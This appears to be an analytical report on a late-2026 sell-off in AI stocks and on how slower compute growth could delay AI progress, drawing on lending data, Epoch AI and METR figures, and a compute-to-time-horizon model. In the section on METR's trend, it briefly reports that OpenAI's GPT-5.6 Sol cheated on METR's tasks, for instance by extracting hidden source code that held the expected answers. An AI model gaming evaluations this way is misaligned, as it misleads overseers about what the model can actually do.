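AI companies fell much further than the index:

| Shares | Period | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia chip index | June record to November 25 | more than 43% |
| Nvidia | October 6 record to its November low | almost half |
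| Broadcom | 2026 high to November 25 | 41% |
| Alphabet | midyear to November 25 | 35% |
| CoreWeave and Nebius (neoclouds) | October 6 to November 5 | half or more |

Most of these figures come from CNA (2026). The Nvidia figure comes from Head Topics' *US Stocks Rise as Nvidia and AI Shares Extend Recovery*, and the neocloud figure from The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*. Chip shares peaked in June, so part of their decline came before October.

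Investors sold AI stocks in particular on December 4. Nvidia, which had recovered to 34% below its record by December 1, fell 7.8%, and Oracle fell 9.4% to its lowest close since May 2023. The S&P 500 lost about 1.5%, but more of its companies rose than fell, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

### What lenders charged

The yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 rose to almost 18% on November 25. The US government was paying less than 5% on ten-year debt that day, so about 13 percentage points of CoreWeave's yield reflected the risk that it might not repay. The yield shows roughly what new lenders would demand, though a rise doesn't change the interest on bonds already sold. CoreWeave had $46.9 billion of debt at the end of September and paid $846 million in net interest in the third quarter, or about 7% a year. At 18%, the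 same debt would cost $8.4 billion a year, almost two thirds of the revenue CoreWeave expects for 2026.

Safer borrowers also paid more to borrow. The best-rated datacenter bonds yielded less than 5% at the start of 2026 and about 7% by November, according to a Morgan Stanley strategist cited in Infobae's *Bancos e inversores frenan los préstamos para centros de datos de IA* (2026). The strategist thought such bonds would become much harder to sell if yields neared 8%. Bloomberg had counted at least 18 riskier datacenter financings with yields of 10% or more.

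The investment firm Ares stayed out of loans secured on chips because its chief executive didn't know how to judge how fast the chips would lose value. Reuters found banks reluctant to finance new projects even with guarantees from Google or Anthropic. That reluctance matters for frontier labs because Anthropic's chip leases had relied on such guarantees.

Falling share prices were only part of the reason. Banks limit how much they lend to any one industry, and many were near their limit for AI. A lending executive at a large European bank told Bloomberg that selling AI debt to make room for more could take five months. A bank near its limit might have had to turn new borrowers away even if it still had confidence in AI.

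The largest companies could still borrow. They raised tens of billions of dollars in the week of the November 5 fall, and on December 1 Amazon sought to raise $13 billion with bonds that investors can convert into shares. Goldman Sachs expected hyperscalers to issue $420 billion of debt in 2027, up from $250 billion in 2026. Although the cost of insuring Alphabet's debt against default reached a record, the company had little trouble paying its bills.

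### Why investors sold

Debt worried investors first. In October, comments from CoreWeave drew attention to how much datacenter construction relied on borrowing, according to The Business Times' *AI spending fears threaten to swamp Big Tech's strong earnings* (2026). Meta then added $125 billion to its future spending commitments, bringing them to $825 billion. Interest rates were rising too. US consumer prices rose 3.8% in the year to October, and on December 4 traders saw a 95% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates the following week.

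The midterm elections added political risk. Democrats won by wide margins, many local ballots carried measures to restrict datacenters, and investors feared that new rules would slow construction.

Most of the selling had causes like these, and none of them is evidence about how fast models are improving. The Associated Press describes a deeper concern, that AI may not produce enough profit and productivity to justify the investment. Such a shortfall could delay AI's effect on the economy, but investors had few new facts about the concern until December.

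OpenAI's annualized revenue grew by more than 70% in the third quarter, then stalled. At the end of November it was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal target for the quarter. Xinhua links the shortfall to a muted response to OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. The stall might mean that better models no longer attract many new customers. But customers may have preferred a rival's model, and two months is a short time. A similar stall at Anthropic and Google would be much stronger evidence that demand for better AI was weakening.

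Prices also fell after the opposite kind of news, which suggested that AI might be more capable than investors had assumed. Anthropic announced that its models had found a theoretical way to solve mathematical problems on which encryption depends, though nobody can yet use it for a practical attack. The company's shares fell more than 4% on December 1 before recovering. Bitcoin dropped by nearly 12% at one point on December 4, and NDTV Profit attributes the slump partly to fears that AI and quantum computing could break the security of digital currencies.

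### What happened to spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). In late October, after three weeks of falling prices, they left their combined spending plans for 2026 almost unchanged. Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet said its spending would "increase significantly". Alphabet's commitments to buy components and other supplies had risen from $707 billion in June to $924 billion by the end of September.

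However, CNA's *CoreWeave raises revenue forecast as AI demand defies growing doubts* (2026) found hints of delayed projects and slower spending growth in the same companies' results. The older businesses that pay for much of the construction were also slowing. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reported that Amazon's online stores grew by only 2% in the third quarter, and its advertising by 11%, the slowest rate since the company began reporting advertising separately in 2022. All these plans date from before the worst of the falls, so they show only how the companies responded to a mild decline.

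CoreWeave reported on November 10, after its shares had lost more than 40% in a month. It said it would not take on unsecured debt at the yields then on offer, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave targets 2028 profitability as AI demand surges*. Yet it also raised the low end of its 2026 spending plan from $35 billion to $37 billion. It could do both because it borrows mainly against signed contracts:

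1. A customer agrees to rent computing power, and may pay part of the price in advance. CoreWeave expected $9 billion in prepayments and deposits within three months.
2. Lenders commit to a loan tied to that contract, and CoreWeave draws the money as it builds.
3. The customer's payments cover the interest and repay the loan.

This arrangement protects construction from a fall in CoreWeave's shares and bonds, at least while its customers can pay. According to Asianet Newsable's *CoreWeave Says Demand Is Outstripping Capacity*, customers wanted ten times as much computing power as CoreWeave had available through 2027. The company had a strong incentive to reassure investors, though. It also still needs new bank loans as it signs new contracts.

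Other neoclouds looked less secure. 정 (2026) reports in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* that Anthropic might cancel a $45 billion contract with the British company Nscale if Nscale couldn't finance a datacenter in West Virginia or missed its deadlines. This is the clearest case in which a neocloud's trouble with lenders could leave a frontier lab with less computing power. Microsoft tightened its oversight of projects run by Nscale, Nebius and IREN. Late deliveries by companies that rent out AI chips had also held down Microsoft's third-quarter spending, according to UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*. If some of these suppliers fail, Microsoft may get less capacity than it can afford.

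Many datacenters ran into trouble for reasons other than the sell-off. By mid-October, before most of it, developers had delayed or withdrawn at least 47 large US projects in 2026, or failed to win approval for them. They lacked power, permits or money. In Asia, lenders paused billions of dollars in loans in late November because new US export rules threatened the supply of chips to datacenters with Chinese customers. The rules would have worried lenders even without the sell-off. The Straits Times' *Billions in data centre deals grind to halt after AI chip curbs* reported that the affected projects would probably still go ahead.

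### Datacenters that politics might stop

After the midterms, analysts at the Swiss bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk around 30% of the datacenter capacity expected to open in the US in 2028. Goldman Sachs expects US datacenters to need 66 gigawatts of power in 2027, up from 31 in 2025, according to Dagens PS's *Motståndet mot datacenter växer*. At that rate of growth, they would add about 30 gigawatts in 2028. If 30% of that addition failed to open that year, the total would be about 9% below plan, a gap that growth at the same rate would close in around three months.

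The gap would widen if communities kept blocking sites in later years. Even before the elections, local opposition had blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Goldman expected only about 60% of the capacity planned for 2027 to open on time, and about half of the capacity planned for 2028. CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, expected the elections to affect the pace of construction across the industry but not to raise costs by much.

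Politics would be the cause of any capacity lost in this way. Investors sold partly because they expected the pauses, but their selling didn't cause the pauses. Blaming the sell-off for every datacenter missing in 2029 would therefore overstate the delay it caused.

### Two labs that needed investors

Anthropic sold its shares on November 19, the day before the Nasdaq fell 5.28%. The Standard reports that the sale raised $91 billion, while Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) says more than $100 billion. Even the lower figure is almost twice what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. The sale valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, well below the $2 trillion people had first expected. The shares sold for $83, dropped as low as $73.85 on November 25, and had climbed to $110.76 by December 1.

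OpenAI had a harder time raising money. In September it wanted $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By the end of October it had lowered these targets to about $20 billion and $1.25 trillion, and some investors had reduced their commitments as AI shares fell. In mid-November Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* reported that OpenAI had raised $15 billion. On December 1 Exame reported that the round was still unfinished and that OpenAI had postponed its own IPO to the first half of 2027.

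The shortfall is a direct effect of the sell-off on a frontier lab, but it is small so far. Investors still valued OpenAI almost 50% more highly than in March, when it raised $122 billion. Its operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, excluding shares given to staff. At that rate, $20 billion would cover five or six months of losses, on top of whatever remained from March. This is only a rough guide, because operating losses differ from cash spending. Investors from the United Arab Emirates, including a state-backed fund, were likely to be the largest backers, and the deal would give OpenAI the option to lease computing power in the region. State money was already replacing some of the private money, on a modest scale.

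Investors had become choosier. Anthropic's operating loss for the latest quarter was $567 million, compared with about $13.5 billion at OpenAI, and Exame reports that investors questioned why the two companies should have similar valuations. If money moves from a lab with large losses to one with small losses, the frontier may advance at about the same pace, with a different lab in the lead. The outcome would be worse if both labs had to raise money in a deeper slump, because the investors who turned down OpenAI might also turn down Anthropic.

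### What a few weeks can and cannot show

The sell-off gives good evidence about who loses funding first. Neoclouds faced prohibitive interest rates within two months, OpenAI had to settle for less money, and the hyperscalers kept borrowing. It also shows that lenders can change their minds within days, even about projects with strong guarantees. Share buyers came back just as quickly, which counts a little against the idea that investors would avoid AI for years after a fall. But these buyers had been losing money for less than two months, and people may behave differently after two years of losses.

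The sell-off gives almost no evidence about how far a crash would reduce compute, because the machines that arrived in November were ordered long before it. Most boards also never had to decide whether to cut spending, because prices recovered part of their losses within a week.

The next spending figures could be misleading for the same reason. The four largest spenders' plans for 2026 imply capital expenditure of roughly $205 billion to $225 billion in the fourth quarter. If they report that much in early 2027, most of it will have paid for old orders, and if they report less, late deliveries may again be the cause.

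The four companies' 2027 budgets will be more informative. Alphabet has promised details with its fourth-quarter results. UDN expects Alphabet to spend more than $300 billion, but the company's finance chief has promised only a significant increase. Fitzgerald thought the four would probably spend a combined $1 trillion. A total near the $740 billion planned for 2026 would mean that spending had stopped growing, even if no company announced a cut.

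OpenAI's revenue and Alphabet's purchase commitments would also help show whether the money is running out. OpenAI has told investors to expect $105 billion of revenue in 2027, more than twice its annualized revenue in November, and it will struggle to sell shares to the public if growth doesn't resume. A fall in Alphabet's purchase commitments may be the earliest sign, because a company that doubts its plans will stop signing new contracts well before it stops paying for old ones.

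## How much slower compute growth would slow AI

If the largest companies kept their 2027 budgets flat, AI developers would still end that year with far more computing power than they started with, because they would add the new chips to their old ones. The effect of lower spending on the world's stock of chips can mostly be calculated, but it is much harder to measure how closely AI progress follows compute.

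### How the stock of chips would grow

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the AI computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continues smoothly, the total stock grows at the same rate and always equals about 1.1 times the current annual rate of sales. About 60% of the world's AI compute would then be less than a year old.

If annual chip sales stopped growing and no chips retired, the stock of chips would rise from 1.1 years' worth of sales to 2.1, 3.1 and then 4.1. It would grow about 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third, reaching about 3.7 times its original size. At the old pace it would have reached that size after 1.4 years, so it would be about 1.6 years behind.

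The stock of computing power keeps falling further behind its old path after sales start to grow again, because sales are three years behind theirs. A year into the recovery, the stock is 2.2 years behind, and the gap then approaches three years. Preventing this would require sales to catch up, but a full catch-up would mean selling almost 16 times as much computing power as the year before, which chip factories couldn't supply.

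This example is too pessimistic in one respect, because a flat budget buys more computing power each year. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective annually, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The table shows how much the stock of computing power would grow each year with and without that improvement, and what would happen if spending fell by half.

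| What happens to sales | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Behind the old path after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power sold stays flat | 1.9-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.6 years |
| Spending stays flat | 2.0-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.2 years |
| Spending halves, then stays flat | 1.5-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.8 years |

Halving the budget delays AI progress only about seven months more than freezing it does. Most of the delay comes from the end of budget growth, so a crash could cause much of it even if no company spent less than it did the year before.

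With flat sales of computing power, chip retirements would at first slow the growth of the total stock only a little. If chips last four years, as Dean assumed for *AI 2027*, those retired in the first three years date from when sales were far lower. Retirements would cut growth in the third year from about 1.32-fold to 1.25-fold. But after the fourth year, the stock would stop growing.

### How much of it the labs could take

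A frontier lab can get more compute even if the world's stock of AI compute doesn't grow, by using a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%. With xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta included, the total was probably still under half. The rest ran other companies' language models, systems that recommend videos and advertisements, and AI for fields such as biology and robotics.

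The leading labs' share of the world's AI compute was already growing before the sell-off. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's total tripled each year. Epoch AI calculates that if the two largest labs started with a 20% share and these growth rates continued, they would double their share in 2.5 years and use about 80% of the world's AI compute within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the total.

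The two labs would run out of room to raise their share of the world's computing power sooner if chip sales stopped growing. To keep growing 2.5-fold a year while sales of computing power stayed flat, they would have to raise their share from 20% to 26% after one year, 44% after two and 83% after three. In the fourth year, they would need more chips than the world had. In principle, then, the labs could maintain their growth for about three years after sales stopped growing.

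AI labs could offset slower compute growth by taking a larger share of existing compute, but they would have to pay for it, and a crash would leave them short of money. They would also need the owners' cooperation. Five hyperscalers held about 71% of the world's AI compute in late 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google could help its own lab most easily. Google DeepMind probably uses slightly less than half of the company's compute, so Google could double the lab's supply without buying more chips. That would make up for about nine months of growth at 2.5-fold a year. But about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, whose customers help pay for the chips, and Google would have to turn some of them away.

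### A model linking compute to time horizon

The most explicit attempt to turn slower compute growth into later AI is the model that Whitfill and colleagues published in November 2025. It predicts METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete, using two equations. The first describes how capable a model is:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A measures the quality of the methods. If better methods let a developer get the same result from half the compute, A has doubled. F stands for whatever relationship connects the two sides. The second equation describes how methods improve:

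dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which A rises, and E is the compute available for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much running more experiments helps. Because the exponent β is greater than zero, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last.

The argument then takes three steps:

1. From the first equation, the growth rate of the time horizon is the growth rate of training compute plus that of methods, multiplied by a number γ. This number is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute (A × C) rises by 1%.
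2. Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of methods, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. As methods improve, the bottom of that fraction grows and drags the rate down. The rate can hold steady only if experimental compute keeps growing too. In the long run methods grow λ/β times as fast as experimental compute.
3. If training and experimental compute both keep pace with total research compute, the two parts combine. The horizon's growth rate is then γ(1 + λ/β) times the growth rate of research compute.

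If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. Half as fast means half the exponential rate, so compute that was growing fivefold a year would grow about 2.2-fold, since 2.2 × 2.2 is about 5.

Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and take an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work on OpenAI. With these numbers, ten times the training compute would lengthen the horizon 2.8-fold if methods didn't change. Ten times the compute for both training and experiments would eventually lengthen it 7.7-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, more than half the benefit comes directly from larger training runs, and the rest from the better methods that more experiments produce.

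The most disputable assumption is that only experimental compute improves methods. The second equation includes no researchers, human or AI, so the model cannot produce runaway progress in software.

Counting human researchers as an input changes the result only slightly. If they account for about two thirds of the research input and OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The effect remains large because compute is also used directly to train AI models. After a crash, a lab would probably hire fewer people too, which would bring the result back toward 50%.

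### The test on Llama and Qwen models

If the first equation is right and F has the simple form that the model requires, AI models built with the same methods but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line when time horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales. Two published model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, made it possible to test this because each comes in several sizes built with nearly the same methods.

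Whitfill and colleagues estimated the Qwen models' time horizons from their scores on other benchmarks. They measured the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does. The 30 data points covered about four orders of magnitude of training compute. Within each combination of model family and benchmark, a common slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon. That rose to 95% after they adjusted for Meta having trained its small and large models on the same body of text, which wastes some of the larger models' compute.

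This is decent evidence that more training compute lengthens the time horizon at a steady rate, but it doesn't test the second equation, because comparing models built with the same methods can't show where better methods come from. Both model families are also much weaker than the models of late 2026. Whitfill and colleagues used their framework to estimate that methods improve 3.5-fold a year, but the 95% interval ran from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

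The line also bends slightly at the top, where extra compute seems to help less. Allowing for this lengthens the forecast delays, because each further gain then takes more compute. For week-long tasks at 50% reliability, the delay grows from two years to seven. Including the bend improves the fit only slightly but can more than triple the forecast delay, which is a good reason not to put much weight on any single number from the model.

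### What OpenAI's own plans imply

The paper projects that if research compute kept growing as it did from 2018 to 2025, AI would complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2029. Under OpenAI's projected spending, it would do so four years later, in 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay for the same tasks would be seven years.

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025, and assumed that spending would then keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate. They also assumed that the computing power each dollar buys would keep rising at its historical pace. On this path, OpenAI's compute grows at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. They measured the delay by comparing this path, which is based on an ambitious company's plan, with one where compute keeps growing at its past rate.

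The seven-year delay comes from a slowdown that OpenAI expected even if everything went well, so it doesn't measure the effect of a burst bubble. A crash would cause further delay, which the paper doesn't estimate.

The delay is longer for 80% reliability than for 50% because AI reaches 80% later, so more of the required progress has to happen after 2028, when compute is growing more slowly. A crash would likewise delay distant milestones more than near ones.

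### From a slower pace to a later date

Two rules follow from a model in which progress is proportional to the growth of compute. Suppose a slowdown lasts T years. The progress made in that time would have taken only T × (new rate ÷ old rate) years at the old pace. The rest of the time is lost:

delay from a temporary slowdown = T × (1 − new rate ÷ old rate)

Three years at half the old rate therefore cost a year and a half. If the slowdown is permanent, all the remaining progress takes longer:

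new wait = old wait × (old rate ÷ new rate)

If compute grows at half the rate, a four-year wait for transformative AI becomes eight years. The same calculation applies to a temporary slowdown if AI would arrive before the slowdown ended.

If spending stayed flat, the computing power sold each year would grow 1.3-fold annually instead of 2.5-fold, which is 29% of the old exponential rate. Under the first rule, three years of flat spending would cause a delay of 2.1 years. Under the second, permanently flat spending would make any remaining wait 3.5 times as long.

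These figures overstate the delay for anyone who expects transformative AI soon, because the rules apply the slowdown immediately, while growth in the stock of chips slows gradually. The next table instead models the stock, assuming that transformative AI arrives when the world's stock of compute reaches a certain size, that chips stay in use, and that sales return to growing 2.5-fold a year after a three-year freeze.

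| Wait at the old pace | Delay if spending is flat for 3 years | Delay if spending stays flat for good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 months | 4 months |
| 2 years | 1.4 years | 1.5 years |
| 5 years | 2.1 years | 7.8 years |
| 10 years | 2.1 years | 20 years |

Whether investors ever come back makes no difference if transformative AI was only a year away, but matters more than anything else about the crash if it was ten years away. A three-year freeze delays transformative AI by at most about 2.1 years, however far away it was. A longer delay requires a longer or deeper slump, or a recovery in which sales grow more slowly than before.

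The model can also exaggerate how quickly research would slow if compute stopped growing. Under the proportional rule, progress would then stop. But in the second equation, labs with a fixed amount of experimental compute keep finding better methods, at a declining rate. If β is 1, a value used here only for convenience, and methods initially improve 3.5-fold a year, their growth rate halves after about nine months and takes more than two years to fall to a quarter of its initial value. Whitfill and colleagues ignore this transition because it is short when compute is growing fast, but it would make research slow more gradually in the first years of a severe slump.

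### METR's trend since the model

The model assumes that time horizons grew at a constant rate, but later measurements suggest the rate was rising. In January, METR (2026) published new estimates that increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, 31 of which take people eight hours or more.

| Period of the trend | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
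| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

In November METR released another update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

Compute growth doesn't seem to have sped up the way time horizons have. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025. With the values Whitfill and colleagues use, fourfold growth implies that time horizons should double about every 206 days. This closely matches the long-run trend, but since 2023 horizons have doubled in about two thirds of that time. Something other than total compute must have contributed to the speedup.

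Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and keeps what works, is a likely candidate. Newsroom America credits it with driving the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. If labs moved compute into this kind of training from a small base, it could have grown much faster than their total compute for a few years. Once it takes up a large part of the budget, it can't keep growing that much faster, and progress might then track total compute again. AI's own contribution to research is another possible explanation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined that contribution closely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't judge how much the contribution explains.

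The paper's delays would be shorter if AI kept improving at its faster recent pace. METR estimated a time horizon of 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Five more doublings would bring the horizon to about 167 hours, or a month of work. AI would reach that milestone in summer 2028 at the long-run pace, in September 2027 at the pace since 2023, and in February 2027 at the pace since 2024. OpenAI's projected slowdown doesn't begin until about 2028, too late to delay the milestone at either of the faster paces. A freeze in chip spending at the end of 2026 would delay the September 2027 date by only two or three months.

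### How much the trend can bear

METR calculates a time horizon by measuring how long skilled people take on each task, then fitting a curve that predicts an AI's chance of success from that time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the January set of tasks gives unreliable results above 16 hours, because few of the tasks are hard enough for the best models.

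The newsletter Understanding AI reports that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated so often that the result depended mainly on how METR scored the cheating. For instance, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. Starting from Opus 4.5, the long-run trend predicts about 11 hours for June and the fastest trend about 28, so the three scores fit almost any view of how fast AI was advancing.

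Growth rates are more reliable than individual scores. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. At a doubling time of 131 to 196 days, an error of that size would move a forecast date by five to eight months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

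The more serious problem is that METR's original tasks are tidy. Most involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. The November update added tasks that need judgment, and models did much worse on them. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities, in the rest of its title, as "getting harder to measure".

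Records of real work show a similar trend. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents working alone completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, success rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting a curve like METR's to these four figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. These horizons are far shorter than METR's, but they doubled about every five months, close to METR's rate.

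Progress looks less impressive at 80% reliability. The same curves put the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, though these estimates extrapolate well beyond the data. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* likewise finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

If transformative AI needs systems that handle messy work reliably, it may be further away than the headline trend suggests. More of the progress would then come after a crash, so slower compute growth would delay it more.

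### Slower growth without a crash

All these delays depend on how fast compute would have grown otherwise, and it can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year for long. Growth in new capacity has already slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

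Some limits on compute growth are physical. Dean expected memory and advanced packaging to hold back chip supply, and local opposition has blocked datacenters that companies had the money to build. The computing capacity of the largest datacenter has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Whitfill and colleagues cite Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho's argument that increasing lead times will slow compute growth.

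When demand for chips exceeds supply, a mild fall in investment may not reduce the number of chips made. Suppose factories can make 100 chips and customers want 130. If demand falls by a fifth, customers still want 104, so all 100 chips still sell, though at a lower price. Production would fall only if demand dropped below 100. The market looked somewhat like this in 2026, when the price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose about 30%.

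The economic limit may be harder to overcome. Epoch AI expected annual spending on AI chips and datacenters to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Once the leading labs can no longer take a larger share of compute, sustaining their fourfold growth would require that spending to more than double every year. Even doubling each year would raise it from $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Most hyperscalers already spend more than their operations bring in.

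OpenAI's plans show the same slowdown. It expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts of datacenter capacity in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, whereas it tripled each year in 2024 and 2025.

If growth was going to slow in 2029 anyway, a crash in 2027 would remove only two years of fast growth, so 20 years would be far too long an estimate for the delay from permanently flat spending. But lost compute would also take longer to replace if growth were slower. The LessWrong commenter guessed that a bubble might cut the compute behind models in 2031 by up to a factor of three. A threefold shortfall would take 1.2 years to make up if compute grew 2.5-fold a year, but the commenter expected growth by then to have slowed to little more than the rate at which chips improve. At 1.3-fold a year, it would take about four years.

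That longer delay assumes that spending never recovers. If investors returned, companies could quickly increase their budgets until they reached the physical and economic limits they would have faced without the crash. They would then buy as many chips each year as if the crash had never happened, and the threefold shortfall would shrink as those purchases came to outweigh the ones they had missed.

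## Whether better algorithms and automated research could make up the loss

A lab that can't buy more chips can still get more out of the ones it has by finding better methods. A crash would slow AI progress much less if labs could keep improving their methods without extra money, especially if AI systems could do most of the research.

### How much of the progress comes from methods

Some of the best evidence that methods matter more than spending comes from Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), who wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

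Anthropic could afford that much computing even if it lost a lot of funding. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 69 million hours to do the work, so 24,000 such chips would need about 2,900 hours. At $3 per chip-hour, the run would cost around $210 million, about 5% of what Anthropic spent on research compute in 2025.

Developers have also made models much more capable without improving how well they predict text, which log-perplexity measures (lower is better). IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models, which uses a capability score that combines many benchmarks.

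| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The o3 model scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though the two predict text about equally well. Kaplan attributes gains like this to reinforcement learning. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year on a similar index since August 2025. At that rate, 22 points is more than a year's progress. But reinforcement learning also uses compute, so some of this gain came from spending.

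Most estimates have algorithms improving threefold to sixfold a year. At threefold, a developer needs a third as much compute as a year earlier to get the same result. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites Epoch AI's finding that the compute needed for a given result halves about every eight months, or 2.8-fold a year. It also cites a guess of about fourfold, made in 2025 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about threefold from a study of what open models cost to use.

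Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) give a newer, higher estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*: a gain of about sixfold a year. Because benchmarks usually become too easy within a few years, the researchers placed many benchmarks and models on a single scale to compare models that had never taken the same test.

Even if better methods brought sixfold gains each year, they wouldn't fully make up for a freeze in training compute. If compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve sixfold, effective compute grows 30-fold, and a performance gain that requires ten times the effective compute comes every eight months. If compute stopped growing and methods kept improving at the same rate, each such gain would take 15 months. If methods improved only threefold a year, the time would rise from ten months to 25. Progress would therefore slow by about half even if the crash did no harm to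 research.

### What it takes to find better methods

A crash would probably harm research too, because labs find better methods by running experiments. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Anthropic's spending is consistent with that. Five training runs at $210 million each would account for only a quarter of what the company spent on research compute in 2025, and much of the rest presumably went to the experiments that made those runs so efficient. Whitfill and colleagues go furthest, with a model in which only experimental compute improves methods.

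Some methods also become more valuable as training runs grow. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research group Forethought, reports that in tiny runs of about 10¹⁵ operations, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, did as well as the older LSTM design did with six times the compute. At 10¹⁷ operations the advantage was 28-fold, and extrapolating to the size of the runs in which researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017 gives 91-fold. A lab whose runs had stopped growing would gain less from such a discovery and might overlook it, since an idea that helps greatly in large runs can look unimpressive in small ones.

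Forethought's Tom Davidson thinks this effect is small over the few months between measurements of progress. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. If the company had used the new methods with only 10²⁵ operations, the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, so the new methods would have looked only 2.5 times as efficient. In this example, flat compute would lower the growth rate of efficiency by about a quarter.

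Any damage to research would also take time to appear. OpenAI credits its 2026 gains mostly to long-term investments, and some of the methods behind those gains probably came from experiments it ran years ago. A crash might therefore do little harm to the next generation of models and more to the ones after that.

### Whether researchers can replace compute

Running an experiment takes chips, but someone also has to choose and design it. A lab with fewer chips might test ideas on smaller models, stop failing runs sooner and check its code more carefully before each run. Researchers disagree about how much these measures can make up for having fewer chips.

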